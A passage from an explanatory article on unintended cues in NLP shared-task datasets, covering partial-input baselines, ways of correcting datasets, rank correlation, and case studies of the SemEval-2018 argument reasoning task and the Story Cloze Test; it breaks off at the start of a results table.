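# Unintended cues in shared-task datasets: how scores and rankings change when the cues are removed

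## Shared tasks, unintended cues and how two rankings are compared

A shared task is a competition in which teams build systems for one published problem and the organisers rank them by their scores on a common test set. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by score, during a competition or long after it. People read both as evidence of which system is better at some ability, such as following an argument or repairing a faulty program. Some of the datasets used contain unintended cues, which are features that predict the right answer but have nothing to do with that ability. A system that picks up such a cue can score well without the ability. Researchers who find a cue often publish a corrected dataset, on which each system's absolute score may change, and so may the order of the systems.

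### How a shared task runs

The organisers first release training data, which are questions with their correct answers, and the teams use them to build and tune their systems. Later the organisers release a test set without the answers. Each team submits its system's output by a deadline, and the organisers score all the submissions with a measure they announced beforehand. The resulting table is the official ranking. In some competitions the teams submit the system itself, and a central platform runs it on the test data. *Sharing Is Caring* (Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues, 2017) looked at about 100 shared tasks from 2014 to 2016 and found that roughly nine in ten teams also published a description of their system.

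Shared tasks go back to the 1980s, and in some fields people call them challenges or evaluation campaigns. They are especially common in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021) counted 67 shared tasks at three of the field's conferences in 2020.

Even with perfect data, a system may win partly because its team had more training data or bigger computers, not just because its method was better. In the sample of Nissim and colleagues, teams made up only of company staff finished on average at 0.23 on a scale where 0 is first place and 1 is last, while teams with no company member averaged 0.52. Organisers have tried to reduce these advantages with "closed tracks", in which teams may train only on the supplied data. Closed tracks were already in decline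 by 2017, because most strong systems depend on components that others have trained on outside text.

The hidden test set is meant to stop a system from memorising answers, but it does not protect against unintended cues. Organisers usually produce all the questions together, with the same writers or recording equipment, and then split them into training and test sets, so a cue found throughout the training data is also found throughout the test data. A system that learns the cue in training will benefit from it on the test.

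Open leaderboards have no deadline, so anyone can add a system at any time, and a team can try many versions and publish the best. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team behind the language model Llama 4 submitted 27 private variants to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between chatbots' answers. This raised the scores and obscured the difference between the publicly available version and the one that performed best. A leaderboard can also run for years after the competition that produced its dataset, so a cue has more time to influence what people build.

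### What an unintended cue looks like

Take an invented multiple-choice item. Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden one in the same room?

- (a) Metal is always colder than air.
- (b) Wood gives off heat.
- (c) Metal carries heat away from the hand faster than wood does, so the skin cools more quickly.
- (d) The spoon is wet.

The right answer is (c), and someone who knows a little physics will pick it. A program that always picks the option with the most letters will also pick it, without reading the question. This is harmless in a single item, but suppose the person who wrote the test took more care over right answers than wrong ones, so that the longest option is right in 600 of 1,000 such items. The program then scores 60%, while random guessing would score about 25%.

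None of the 1,000 items contains an error. The fault is in the distribution of the items, so proofreading them one at a time will not find it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) make this point about real data in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*.

Their paper is also the best-documented account of how annotators' habits create cues. It concerns natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For the largest dataset of the time, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), paid workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. They wrote quickly and relied on a few shortcuts. To contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker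 used "not", writing that she is not taking money for any of her sticks. For a neutral sentence, a worker added a purpose, writing that she sells them to help provide for her family. Such additions made neutral hypotheses longer, and half of all hypotheses with at least twelve words were neutral. The instructions added further cues. Their example of an entailment was that there are animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment in the resulting dataset.

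The wording of an assignment can affect how people write. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* that people write in measurably different styles when they compose a whole story, add an ending to someone else's, or add an ending that deliberately makes no sense.

Cues also arise in data that people did not write. If all the genuine voices in a dataset come from one set of microphones and all the faked ones from another, the background noise predicts the label. When a program generates questions from a template, such as "How many chairs are in the room?", the frequency of each answer is a cue. If most rooms have two chairs, answering "two" will usually be correct, even without the video. In programming benchmarks, undeserved scores come from the marking. If the automatic tests try only a few inputs, a program that fails on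 all the others still passes.

### Finding a cue with part of the input

Researchers usually look for a cue by hiding part of every item from a model and measuring how well it still scores, a test called a partial-input baseline. For the spoon item, the model would see the four answers but not the question. A score well above chance means that the answers alone contain information that helps identify the correct one.

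Chance accuracy is 25% with four options that are right equally often, and 50% with two. When the labels are uneven, the fair comparison is with the majority-class baseline, the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports results on ten inference datasets for a model that saw only the hypothesis, and they show how misleading a score can be without this baseline. The model scored 85.27% on a dataset about adjectives by giving the most common label every time, so its score equalled the baseline. On SNLI it scored only 69.00%, but that was about twice the majority-class baseline of 34.28%.

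That paper and the one by Gururangan and colleagues appeared within months of each other in 2018 and made the hypothesis-only test a routine check. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple off-the-shelf classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words. Without the premise, it correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts in which the majority class made up about 35%. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model beat the majority-class baseline on six of their ten datasets. On one of the six, which a program had generated from templates, the model reached 86.57%, compared with 80.6% for the best published result. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, whose hypotheses people had written to order, but the result on the template dataset shows that human writers are not the only source of the problem.

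Unintended cues also remain when language models replace the human writers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis reached high accuracy on inference data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also did much better on other language models' sentences than on SNLI, perhaps because the models produce similar wording.

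A model can sometimes get a high partial-input score by using real knowledge rather than an unintended cue. One of the datasets in the survey by Poliak and colleagues includes the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes". A model that marks this as true without reading the premise may know some biology. Poliak and colleagues allow that such knowledge might count as part of understanding language, whereas a learned link between "not" and contradiction hardly could. The partial-input test can also show that a cue was available, but not whether the systems at the top of a leaderboard used it.

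A low score does not show that a dataset is free of unintended cues either. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audited fourteen benchmarks this way and warns that some cues appear only when a model sees the full input, and that a richer model might find cues that a simple one misses.

### Five kinds of correction

Researchers can remove a known cue in several ways, which differ in how much of the original benchmark they keep.

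| Correction | What the researchers do | What stays as it was | Benchmarks corrected this way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mirroring items | Add a counterpart to each item, in which the same cue goes with the opposite answer | The original items, cue words included | Argument reasoning at SemEval-2018 |
| Collecting new items | Have people write fresh items under different instructions | The task and its format | Story Cloze Test (choosing a story's ending) |
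| Repairing files | Edit the recordings or other files to take the cue out | The list of items and their answers | ASVspoof 2017 (detecting replayed speech) |
| Keeping a subset | Drop the items that carry the cue | Every remaining item, word for word | WMT (translation), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), VSI-Bench (questions about videos) |
| Strengthening the tests | Make the marking stricter | The questions and the submitted answers | SWE-bench (repairing software) |

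Mirroring works because a cue helps a model only if it favours one answer. The word "not" can stay in the text if it appears equally often in right and wrong answers. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) balanced a test of argument comprehension this way, and every model they then tested on it scored at chance.

Gururangan and colleagues also preferred balancing to deletion, for two reasons. First, deleting items can create a new cue. If someone removes every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word then appears only in entailed and neutral sentences, and a system can learn that "no" rules out contradiction. Cues that remain or appear after a correction are called residual cues. Second, deletion can remove items that test the intended ability. An item that depends on the fact that a dog is an animal tests inference, even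 if the word "animal" also predicts the label.

Deletion still has an advantage over rewriting. Namjoo and colleagues point out that rewritten items are new text whose answers must be checked again, while a subset contains only items that have already been checked. But when a model picks the items to discard, as in adversarial filtering, the outcome can favour some systems over others.

The cause of a change in scores is most uncertain when the test items are new. Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, collected new story endings using a scheme that they say "overcomes some of the biases". The system that had led on the old endings did not perform as well on the new ones. The drop could mean that the cue is gone, but the new endings might also be harder for other reasons, and the score alone isn't enough to tell these explanations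 apart.

### Re-scoring and retraining

If a correction only drops items or tightens the marking, researchers can apply the corrected test to the systems' saved answers without running the systems again. This is called re-scoring. Its advantage is that the answers stay the same, so any change in the scores or rankings comes from the correction.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes a scoring error in tests of language models that act as customer-service agents and make changes in a database. The benchmark's checker worked out the correct final state by carrying out the reference solution in that same database, and it did not undo the changes afterwards. Chen's own scoring program read the database again after the session, when it already contained those changes, and passed 4,194 of 4,320 runs on the database check. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions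 in a clean database, 2,883 runs passed. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Agents lost between 24 and 34 points each, and a different agent moved into first place. The error came from how the two programs interacted, not from the questions, and the benchmark's own runner avoids it by reading the result only once. Even so, the case shows how much a ranking can depend on the scoring when the agents' actions stay exactly the same.

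The old systems have no stored answers for mirrored, repaired or newly written items, so researchers must at least run them again, which is possible only if the systems still exist. Researchers must also decide whether to retrain them. A system that learned the cue from the original training data will score lower on a corrected test. Retraining it on corrected data measures how well the same method does when there is no cue to learn, and the two results may be far apart. A method that relied on "not" because it was the easiest pattern available may learn something better once that pattern is gone, or it may learn nothing. A poor result from the old system on a corrected test is therefore evidence about that system, but it doesn't show that the method is poor.

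### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Researchers can compare absolute scores before and after a correction by simple subtraction. To compare the order of the systems, they mostly use one of two rank correlations, Kendall's tau ($\tau$) or Spearman's rho ($\rho$). Both equal 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Tau looks at pairs. With $n$ systems there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A pair is concordant if the same system is ahead in both rankings, and discordant if the two have changed places. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, and no ties,

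$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) gives the share of pairs in the wrong order as $(1-\tau)/2$. A tau of 0.8 therefore means that one pair in ten is in the wrong order.

Rho works from places. If $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s place in one ranking and its place in the other, then, again without ties,

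$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here are four invented systems and two invented corrections, with scores in per cent.

| System | Original score | After correction X | After correction Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 84 | 64 | 82 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 75 |
| C | 77 | 57 | 76 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 69 |

Correction X lowers every score by 20 points. The order is still A, B, C, D, so all six pairs are concordant and both $\tau$ and $\rho$ are 1. Correction Y lowers no score by more than five points, but B and C change places. Five pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$. B and C have each moved by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.80$. The size of the drop in scores therefore doesn't determine whether the ranking changes.

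A result close to correction X occurred in natural language inference. Gururangan and colleagues trained three strong models on the ordinary SNLI training data and tested them on the "hard" part of the test set, the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. Accuracy fell from 84.7, 85.8 and 86.5% on the full test set to 69.4, 71.3 and 72.7% on the hard part. The order did not change, so tau is 1. This is weak evidence, because a random shuffle of three systems would reproduce the order one time in six. However, the order also stayed the same on both MultiNLI test sets.

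Scores can also rise. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), which revises a benchmark for video-generation models, reports that a new form of its score raised every model's result without changing the ranking. It also reports meaningful differences in rank between the original evaluation and the verified one.

Two changes to a ranking can give the same tau but different values of rho. If A drops behind both B and C, two pairs flip, tau is 0.33 and rho is 0.40. If A and B swap places and so do C and D, two pairs also flip and tau is still 0.33, but rho is 0.60. Rho squares the distance each system moves, so one move of two places lowers it more than two moves of one place.

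Neither coefficient reflects where in the table a change happens. Swapping A and B in the example would also have given 0.67 and 0.80, but it would have changed the winner. A single swap of neighbours also lowers tau more in a short list, to 0.67 among four systems but only to 0.98 among fourteen. Two rankings of a short list can also agree by chance. Of the 24 possible orders of four systems, four have a tau of 0.67 or more with any given ranking. A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many systems it covers and whether the leader changed. Neighbours in a table also often have scores so close that sampling noise alone could swap them.

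When a correction keeps only a subset of the items, researchers can use a random-removal control to check whether the smaller number of items could explain the changes in ranking. They delete the same number of items at random, many times, and compute the rank correlation with the full benchmark each time. If the corrected subset agrees with the full benchmark about as well as the random subsets do, the smaller number of items may be enough to explain the changes. Namjoo and colleagues found this level of agreement for their cleaned version of TruthfulQA.

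## SemEval-2018 argument reasoning: balancing the cue words

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task was one of the competitions at SemEval-2018, a workshop that hosts shared tasks on the meaning of text. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants, and the system has to choose the right one. A warrant is the usually unspoken assumption that connects a reason to a claim. For example, someone who says "it's raining, so take an umbrella" is assuming that getting wet is bad.

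Niven and Kao illustrate the task with an item from the test set. The claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. Of the two candidate warrants, the correct one is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. If they all did, people who chose another search engine would still end up at Google, and the argument would support the claim that Google is a harmful monopoly. Every item is designed so that the wrong warrant leads from the same reason to the opposite claim.

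The way people wrote the items also created the cue. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) started from readers' comments on New York Times debates. Paid workers picked out a commenter's reason and shortened it. Workers then wrote the wrong warrant first, explaining why this reason might support the opposite claim. Workers later changed that sentence as little as possible so that it supported the original claim. Adding "not" is an easy way to do this, so "not" appeared more often in the right warrant than in the wrong one.

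The organisers divided the resulting 1,970 items by the year of the debate. The 1,210 items from 2011 to 2015 were for training, the 316 from 2016 for validation, and the 444 from 2017 for testing.

### The official ranking

Twenty-one systems took part. According to the official report, *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018), GIST won with 71.2%, followed by two systems at 60.6% and 60.4%. The rest scored below 60%. Niven and Kao write that all but one system failed to exceed 60%, which is slightly wrong because three exceeded it, but GIST did lead by more than ten points. The organisers' random guesser scored 52.7%, ahead of four competitors.

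Only the top three systems were significantly better than that guesser. GIST was also significantly better than every other system, but the runner-up was not significantly better than the system in thirteenth place.

In *GIST at SemEval-2018 Task 12*, Choi and Lee describe the winning method as transfer from natural language inference, in which they first trained a network on inference data and then reused it for the warrants. The organisers took this as a hint that outside knowledge might be the key to the task. Another possibility is that the transfer brought along a sensitivity to negation, since the inference data came from SNLI and MultiNLI, and in SNLI the word "not" is a cue for contradiction.

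The organisers noticed the negation problem themselves. In the 32 test items that every system solved, the right warrant contained a negation. For the claim that comment sections have failed, for example, the right warrant was that propaganda is not the grease of the democratic wheels, and the wrong one was that it is. In the 13 items that no system solved, the negation tended to be in the wrong warrant. One of these had the same claim and reason as the Google item above, but the right warrant was that people can opt out of being indexed, and the wrong one was that they cannot. Habernal and colleagues proposed fixing this by doubling the test set, giving each item a partner with the opposite claim and the warrants switched, but they did not do so for the competition.

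Niven and Kao then fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google had pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, by training it further on the 1,210 items. Its best score was 77%, compared with a human average of 79.8%. The human figure is the mean of all 173 people whom the dataset's creators tested, including some who had studied logic or argumentation, although Niven and Kao call it "untrained". Those with extensive training averaged 90.9%.

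BERT's 77% was the best of 20 runs that differed only in their random starting values. In five of them, training failed and the model stayed near chance. The median was 71.2%, exactly GIST's official score, so a typical BERT run would have tied for first place.

### How much the word "not" is worth

Niven and Kao define three quantities for a cue $k$, such as a word, in a dataset of $n$ items. Its applicability $\alpha_k$ is the number of items in which the cue occurs in one warrant but not the other. Its productivity $\pi_k$ is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is correct. Its coverage $\xi_k = \alpha_k/n$ is the share of all items to which the cue applies. With two warrants per item, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 0.5.

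From these numbers one can work out the score of a very simple program, which chooses the warrant with the cue wherever the cue applies and guesses everywhere else:

$$\text{score} = \xi_k\pi_k + \frac{1-\xi_k}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \xi_k\left(\pi_k - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

For "not", the strongest single-word cue that Niven and Kao found, the results differ a good deal between the parts of the dataset.

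| Part of the data | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Score of the simple program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 59.9% |
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55.3% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 51.5% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57.0% |

The program scores almost 60% on the training items, so a model can do better in training by relying on "not". The cue barely helps on the test items. It applies to about 342 of the 444, and the program gets roughly 178 of those right and 164 wrong. So many competitors may have scored in the fifties partly because their models had learned to use a cue from the older debates that was nearly useless on the debates of 2017.

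So "not" alone cannot explain BERT's score. But when Niven and Kao trained and tested BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim and the reason, its best run reached 71% and its median was 67.5%, so other cues must have contributed. Niven and Kao list common words such as "is", "do" and "are", which were less productive than "not", and the pairs "will not" and "cannot", which were highly productive. A much simpler model that only averages word vectors got about 57% from the warrants, the same as it got from the full items. BERT evidently combined cues in ways the simpler model could not. On the items it found easiest, BERT relied less on "not" than the simpler models did, and Niven and Kao interpret this as BERT having learned when to ignore the word.

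Some of the 71% might also come from knowledge of the world. A model that had learned the fact that other search engines don't redirect to Google could choose the right warrant without reading the claim. That would still not be argument comprehension, because the right warrant in this task is the one the argument needs, whether or not it is true. In an example from Habernal and colleagues, a commenter argues that marijuana is not a gateway drug because milk isn't one either, and the right warrant is that milk is similar to marijuana.

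Niven and Kao account for all of BERT's 77% by adding up results from three separate experiments. BERT's best run scored 71% with the warrants alone, adding the reason raised this by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. But the median fell from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added, and to 50.3% with the claim added instead. The corrected dataset gives stronger evidence than this sum, which uses only the luckiest run from each experiment.

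### Why the mirrored test set defeats any rule that ignores the claim

Niven and Kao made the correction that the organisers had proposed. They kept each item and added a copy with the claim negated and the other warrant marked as right. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the reason is unchanged, and the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Most of the negated claims in the validation and test sets already existed elsewhere in the dataset, and a native speaker of English wrote the rest. The test set grew from 444 items to 888.

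On this set, any deterministic rule that does not use the claim scores exactly 50%. Suppose item $i$ has claim $c_i$, reason $r_i$, right warrant $w_i$ and wrong warrant $a_i$. Its copy has claim $\neg c_i$ and the same reason and warrants, but $a_i$ is the right warrant. Without the claim, the rule has the same input for both items, $r_i$ and the pair $\{w_i, a_i\}$, so it gives the same answer for both, provided the warrants appear in the same order or the rule ignores their order. That answer is right for exactly one of the two, so the rule gets $n$ of the $2n$ items right. A rule that chooses at random, taking $w_i$ with probability $p_i$, gets an expected $p_i + (1 - p_i) = 1$ right answer per pair, which is again 50%.

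The proof covers every cue in the warrants, including those nobody has found. "Not" still appears in only one of the two warrants in the same share of items as before, but its productivity is now exactly 0.5, as is that of every other word or combination of words in the warrants. Factual knowledge about the warrants does not help either, unless the system connects it with the claim.

BERT's scores are consistent with this. With the claim hidden, it scored between 50.0% and 50.2% on the mirrored test, whether it was given the warrants alone or the reason as well. With the full items, its best run reached 53.3% and its mean was 50.4%. When Niven and Kao repeated the experiments after fixing a bug in the random seeds, BERT's best run reached 53.9%. Two simpler models also scored 50%.

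However, mirroring does not remove cues that involve the claim. For example, a rule could choose the warrant with "not" if the claim contains "not", and the warrant without it otherwise. This rule is right on the Google item, where both the claim and the right warrant contain a negation, and on the mirrored copy, where neither does. Negating the claim changes both the rule's answer and the right answer, so the rule is either right on both versions of an item or wrong on both, and it scores the same on the mirrored set as on the original.

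When Niven and Kao also trained on mirrored data, scores rose above chance, which they attributed to statistical patterns that run across claims and warrants. They reported the 53.3% for models trained on the original claims instead, so that such patterns would differ between the training and test data. They got this detail wrong in the first published version of their paper and corrected it in an erratum. The choice of training data greatly affects how the fall to 53% should be interpreted.

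### The ranking after the correction

Niven and Kao tested BERT and a few simple models, and asked for other systems to be evaluated on the corrected set. The organisers had put every team's final submission and the scoring scripts online when they published the official results in February 2018. But those submissions had no answers for the mirrored items, so evaluating the old systems meant getting them running again.

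Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, ran six of the 21 systems, including the top four, on the corrected data. Five teams had released their code, and Rodrigues and colleagues rebuilt the sixth system, TakeLab, from its description. Before using the corrected data, they checked that the systems still performed roughly as they had in the competition.

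| System | Official place | Official score | Score when re-run | Score on corrected set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GIST | 1 | 71.2% | 71.4% | 50.0% |
| BLCU NLP | 2 | 60.6% | 64.2% | 46.6% |
| ECNU | 3 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 49.8% |
| NLITrans | 4 | 59.0% | 62.3% | 55.5% |
| SNU IDS | 12 | 56.5% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| TakeLab | 16 | 54.1% | 54.1% | 52.3% |

GIST lost its entire lead on the corrected set. Of the 15 pairs of systems, 11 are in the opposite order from the official ranking, for a Kendall's tau of −0.47. Tau is −0.33 against the re-run scores, which are the fairer comparison because the same people ran the same code.

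A program that guesses on 888 items will score between about 46.6% and 53.4% in 95 of 100 attempts, and five of the six scores lie in that range. The order of those five is probably noise, so it doesn't show that the ranking has reversed. There is no longer evidence that GIST is better than TakeLab at understanding arguments, but the scores don't show that TakeLab is better either.

NLITrans, Niven and Kao's own entry, is the exception. Random guessing would be very unlikely to produce its score of 55.5%. But the score doesn't establish that NLITrans follows arguments, since a rule that matches negations could also score above 50%. Rodrigues and colleagues list a corrected training set of 2,420 items, twice the original number. If the added half consists of items with negated claims, NLITrans was trained in a way that makes such rules learnable again.

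Rodrigues and colleagues left out the other 15 systems, so a full corrected ranking would have to add at least those. That might not be worth the effort, because most of the 15 were hard to distinguish from random guessing on the original test, where the cues were still available.

### Did BERT learn nothing about arguments?

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". But they trained it on the original items and tested it on a set in which half the items were of a new kind, with negated claims. Perhaps BERT had learned something but did worse because the new items were unfamiliar.

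The size of the drop counts against the simplest form of this idea, that the copies confused BERT so much that it could only guess. Half of the mirrored test is the original test, on which BERT's median score was 71%. If it still got 71% on that half and guessed on the copies, its overall score would be about 60%. To score 50% overall, it would have to get only 29% on the copies, which means mostly choosing the same answer whichever claim it is given, as a model that ignores the claim would.

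This argument doesn't account for how Niven and Kao chose which version of the model to keep. They kept the one with the best validation score from each run, and for these runs the validation set was mirrored too. A version that had learned the warrant cues would have had no advantage on that set, so the versions they kept may have scored below 71% on the original half. Separate scores for the two halves would show whether they did.

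If BERT did ignore the claim, its training did little to discourage that, because each pair of warrants in the original data comes with only one claim. Mirrored training data, which adds items with opposite claims, would penalize a model for ignoring the claim, but the results of such training are mixed. When Habernal and colleagues tried it in 2017, their networks did no better than guessing, even on the original test. The researchers blamed the similarity of the claims, which often differ by a single negation. Niven and Kao's result suggests that the extra items had instead cancelled the cues those networks depended on. BERT did score above chance with such training, but apparently by using patterns that mirroring leaves in place.

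Testing models without training them on the task avoids the problem of training data. In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) joined the reason, each warrant and the claim into a passage, and chose the warrant whose passage a language model gave the higher probability. The larger version of BERT scored 47.7% on the original set and 51.7% on the corrected one. The larger version of RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained on far more text, scored 54.3% and 59.9%. These results show no sign that bad training data had masked an ability in BERT. RoBERTa may have had a little of that ability, though a preference for passages with matching negations could also have raised its scores.

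All nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored higher on the corrected set, probably because the cue had lowered their scores on the original. Habernal and colleagues had noticed that right warrants can sound less natural because they were rewritten from wrong ones, so their language-model baseline chose the less probable warrant. A method that chooses the more probable one would lose points on the original set and regain them on the corrected set, where mirroring cancels the effect. The ranking also changed. RoBERTa overtook XLNet for first place, and tau between the two rankings is 0.50, though many of the gaps are only a point or two.

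It is also unclear how hard the copies are for people. Each copy depends on the argument from the wrong warrant to the opposite claim, which the dataset's creators accepted if workers rated its logic at least 0.68 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2. Zhou and colleagues list human performance as 90.9% on both sets, but that figure comes from highly trained people working on the original items. A system that understood arguments might therefore score somewhat lower on the copies, but any added difficulty could not explain a fall to 50%.

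Niven and Kao's verdict is close to right for the fine-tuned models they tested, because what those models had learned did not help them connect a warrant with a claim. It is too broad as a statement about what BERT could have learned from better data, since 1,210 items on which a model can do well by ignoring the claim are a poor test of that.

### Newer models and the old test set

Language models have since become much better at the original task. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 46 argumentation tasks and tests models without fine-tuning, giving them instructions and, in some cases, four solved examples. With examples, Llama-3.3-70b reached a macro F1 score of 0.908 and Qwen3-32b reached 0.876. Without examples, they scored 0.865 and 0.850. Macro F1 is close to accuracy when a test has two answers that are right about equally often. Both are open models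 from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer among the strongest.

The scores were much lower, at 0.549 and 0.673, when Ajjour and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step. The difference probably has little to do with understanding, because Qwen3-32b ran out of space before answering 78% of the argument-reasoning items, which were then labelled at random. Llama-3.3-70b sometimes did not follow the required answer format.

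The cues that BERT used don't easily explain the good results. A model is unlikely to learn subtle word statistics from four examples, and choosing warrants by the word "not" scores only 51.5% on the test items. But ArgBench uses the original test set, although Niven and Kao urged in 2019 that the corrected one become the standard. A model could still do well on the original by recognising which warrant is true, or because it saw the items during pre-training, since the dataset has been public for years. Testing on the 444 mirrored copies would expose a model that chooses the true warrant regardless of the claim, and would take only 444 more prompts per model.

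## The Story Cloze Test: new endings and a changed leader

Mirroring pushed nearly every system in the argument task down to chance, which left no real ranking to compare. The Story Cloze Test got newly written items instead, and some systems still scored well above chance on them. Each item gives the first four sentences of an everyday story and two possible fifth sentences, and the system has to choose the ending that makes sense. In one item, Gina loses her phone at her grandparents' house, remembers that she was in the car earlier, and runs outside with her father's keys. In the right ending she finds the phone in the car, and in the wrong one she doesn't want it any more.

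*A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) introduced the test to replace an older one, in which programs guessed a missing event. Guessing the most common events had worked very well on the older test, so the new test's creators took precautions. They showed paid workers the first four sentences of a story and asked for one right and one wrong ending. Both endings had to include a character from the story and be realistic when read alone. The same worker wrote both, so differences in style between workers couldn't reveal the answer. Three other people then judged each completed story, and the creators kept only the items on which all three agreed about both endings. This filtering reduced 13,500 items to 3,742, half for validation and half for testing. It is also why human accuracy on the test is 100%.

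The test's creators checked whether the endings alone gave away the answer. A program that ignored the story and chose the ending whose main event got more search-engine hits scored 52.0%, close to chance. Their best system, a neural network, scored only 58.5%.

### The 2017 competition

Eight teams entered the test's first shared task, at the LSDSem workshop in April 2017. Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues (2017) report in *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task* that a system called msap won with 75.2%, ahead of cogcomp with 74.4%. The other six scored between 60.4% and 72.8%. The competition was not blind, because the organisers reused the test set from 2016.

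The official training data were 98,159 complete stories with no wrong endings. A system trained on them could learn what stories are like, but not how wrong endings differ from right ones. The validation set had both kinds of ending, and several teams trained on it. In *Pay Attention to the Ending*, Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017) trained a neural network on only the 1,871 validation items and reached 74.7% accuracy.

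The winning system, by Schwartz and colleagues, combined a language model with a simple classifier. The language model compared how probable an ending was with and without the story before it, and scored 67.7% by itself. The classifier used only the endings and scored 72.4%, which would have placed third of eight. Cai and colleagues independently got 72.5% from endings alone, and adding the stories raised their score by only about two points.

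Mostafazadeh and colleagues left open whether the endings-only classifier relied on an artifact of how people made the test or on something general about how stories end.

### What the endings gave away

Cai and colleagues tried several rules that need no training. Choosing the ending with the more positive sentiment was right 58.7% of the time, choosing the one with fewer negation words 55.4%, and choosing the longer one 53.2%. The negation rule applied to only 20.7% of the items. If the program guessed at random on the rest, it was right on about 76% of the items where the rule applied, so negation was a strong cue but often missing. In the argument task, by contrast, "not" favoured the right answer.

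Right and wrong endings also used different words. "Great", "new" and "found" were among the 50 most common words only in right endings, and "never" and "hated" only in wrong ones. Schwartz and colleagues found that wrong endings were more likely to start with a name, while right endings used more pronouns. Sharma and colleagues noticed that "pizza" was common in wrong endings. They suggest that workers replaced an object in the right ending with the first ordinary thing that came to mind.

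To measure these traces together, Sharma and colleagues built EndingReg, another classifier that uses only the endings, and it scored 71.5%. It scored 50.3% with only sentence length, sentiment and grammatical complexity, and 69.7% with only short sequences of words and parts of speech, so this classifier relied mainly on wording. The 50.3% is hard to reconcile with the 58.7% that Cai and colleagues got from sentiment alone, though the two groups used different sentiment tools.

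Some of these answers may have come from common sense rather than unintended cues. Cai and colleagues gave a person 100 pairs of endings without the stories, and he chose the correct ending in 78. In one pair, the first ending had glasses fixing someone's headaches and the second had an optometrist handing out comfortable sneakers. A classifier that counts sentence fragments is unlikely to be able to use common sense to choose between such endings, but a large pre-trained model might.

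### Writing version 1.5

There was already some evidence that better instructions for writers could help. Schwartz and colleagues had applied their classifier to COPA, an older test of cause and effect whose writers had to be brief and avoid names, and the classifier scored only 53.2%. COPA's smaller size may partly explain the low score.

Sharma and colleagues collected 5,000 new five-sentence stories and tried two ways of getting wrong endings for them.

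- **Writing both endings.** As in 2016, a worker saw four sentences and wrote a right and a wrong ending. The new rules were that both had to stay on the story's subject, their lengths could differ by at most two words, and their tone should be similar where possible.
- **Altering the real ending.** A worker saw the whole story and changed its fifth sentence so that the story no longer made sense. The new sentence had to make sense alone and stay within three words of the original length. Just putting "not" in front of a verb or description was against the rules.

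The second method leaves the writer less freedom because most of the sentence is already there. EndingReg scored 69.5% on the second method's endings and 70.9% on the first's, so Sharma and colleagues judged the second method slightly better. Three people then checked each story with each ending, and an item was kept only if all three confirmed both endings. The resulting version 1.5 has 1,571 items each for validation and testing.

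Right and wrong endings differed about half as much in their word and character patterns as they did in version 1.0. New instructions give a weaker guarantee than mirroring, because they can only reduce the cues that somebody thought of.

### The scores before and after

By February 2018 an improved cogcomp led the public leaderboard with 77.6%. It considered the sequence of events, how the story's sentiment changed and whether its topic stayed consistent. Sharma and colleagues compared it with EndingReg and three simple baselines on both versions of the test.

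| System | How it chooses an ending | Version 1.0 test | Version 1.5 test | Change in points |
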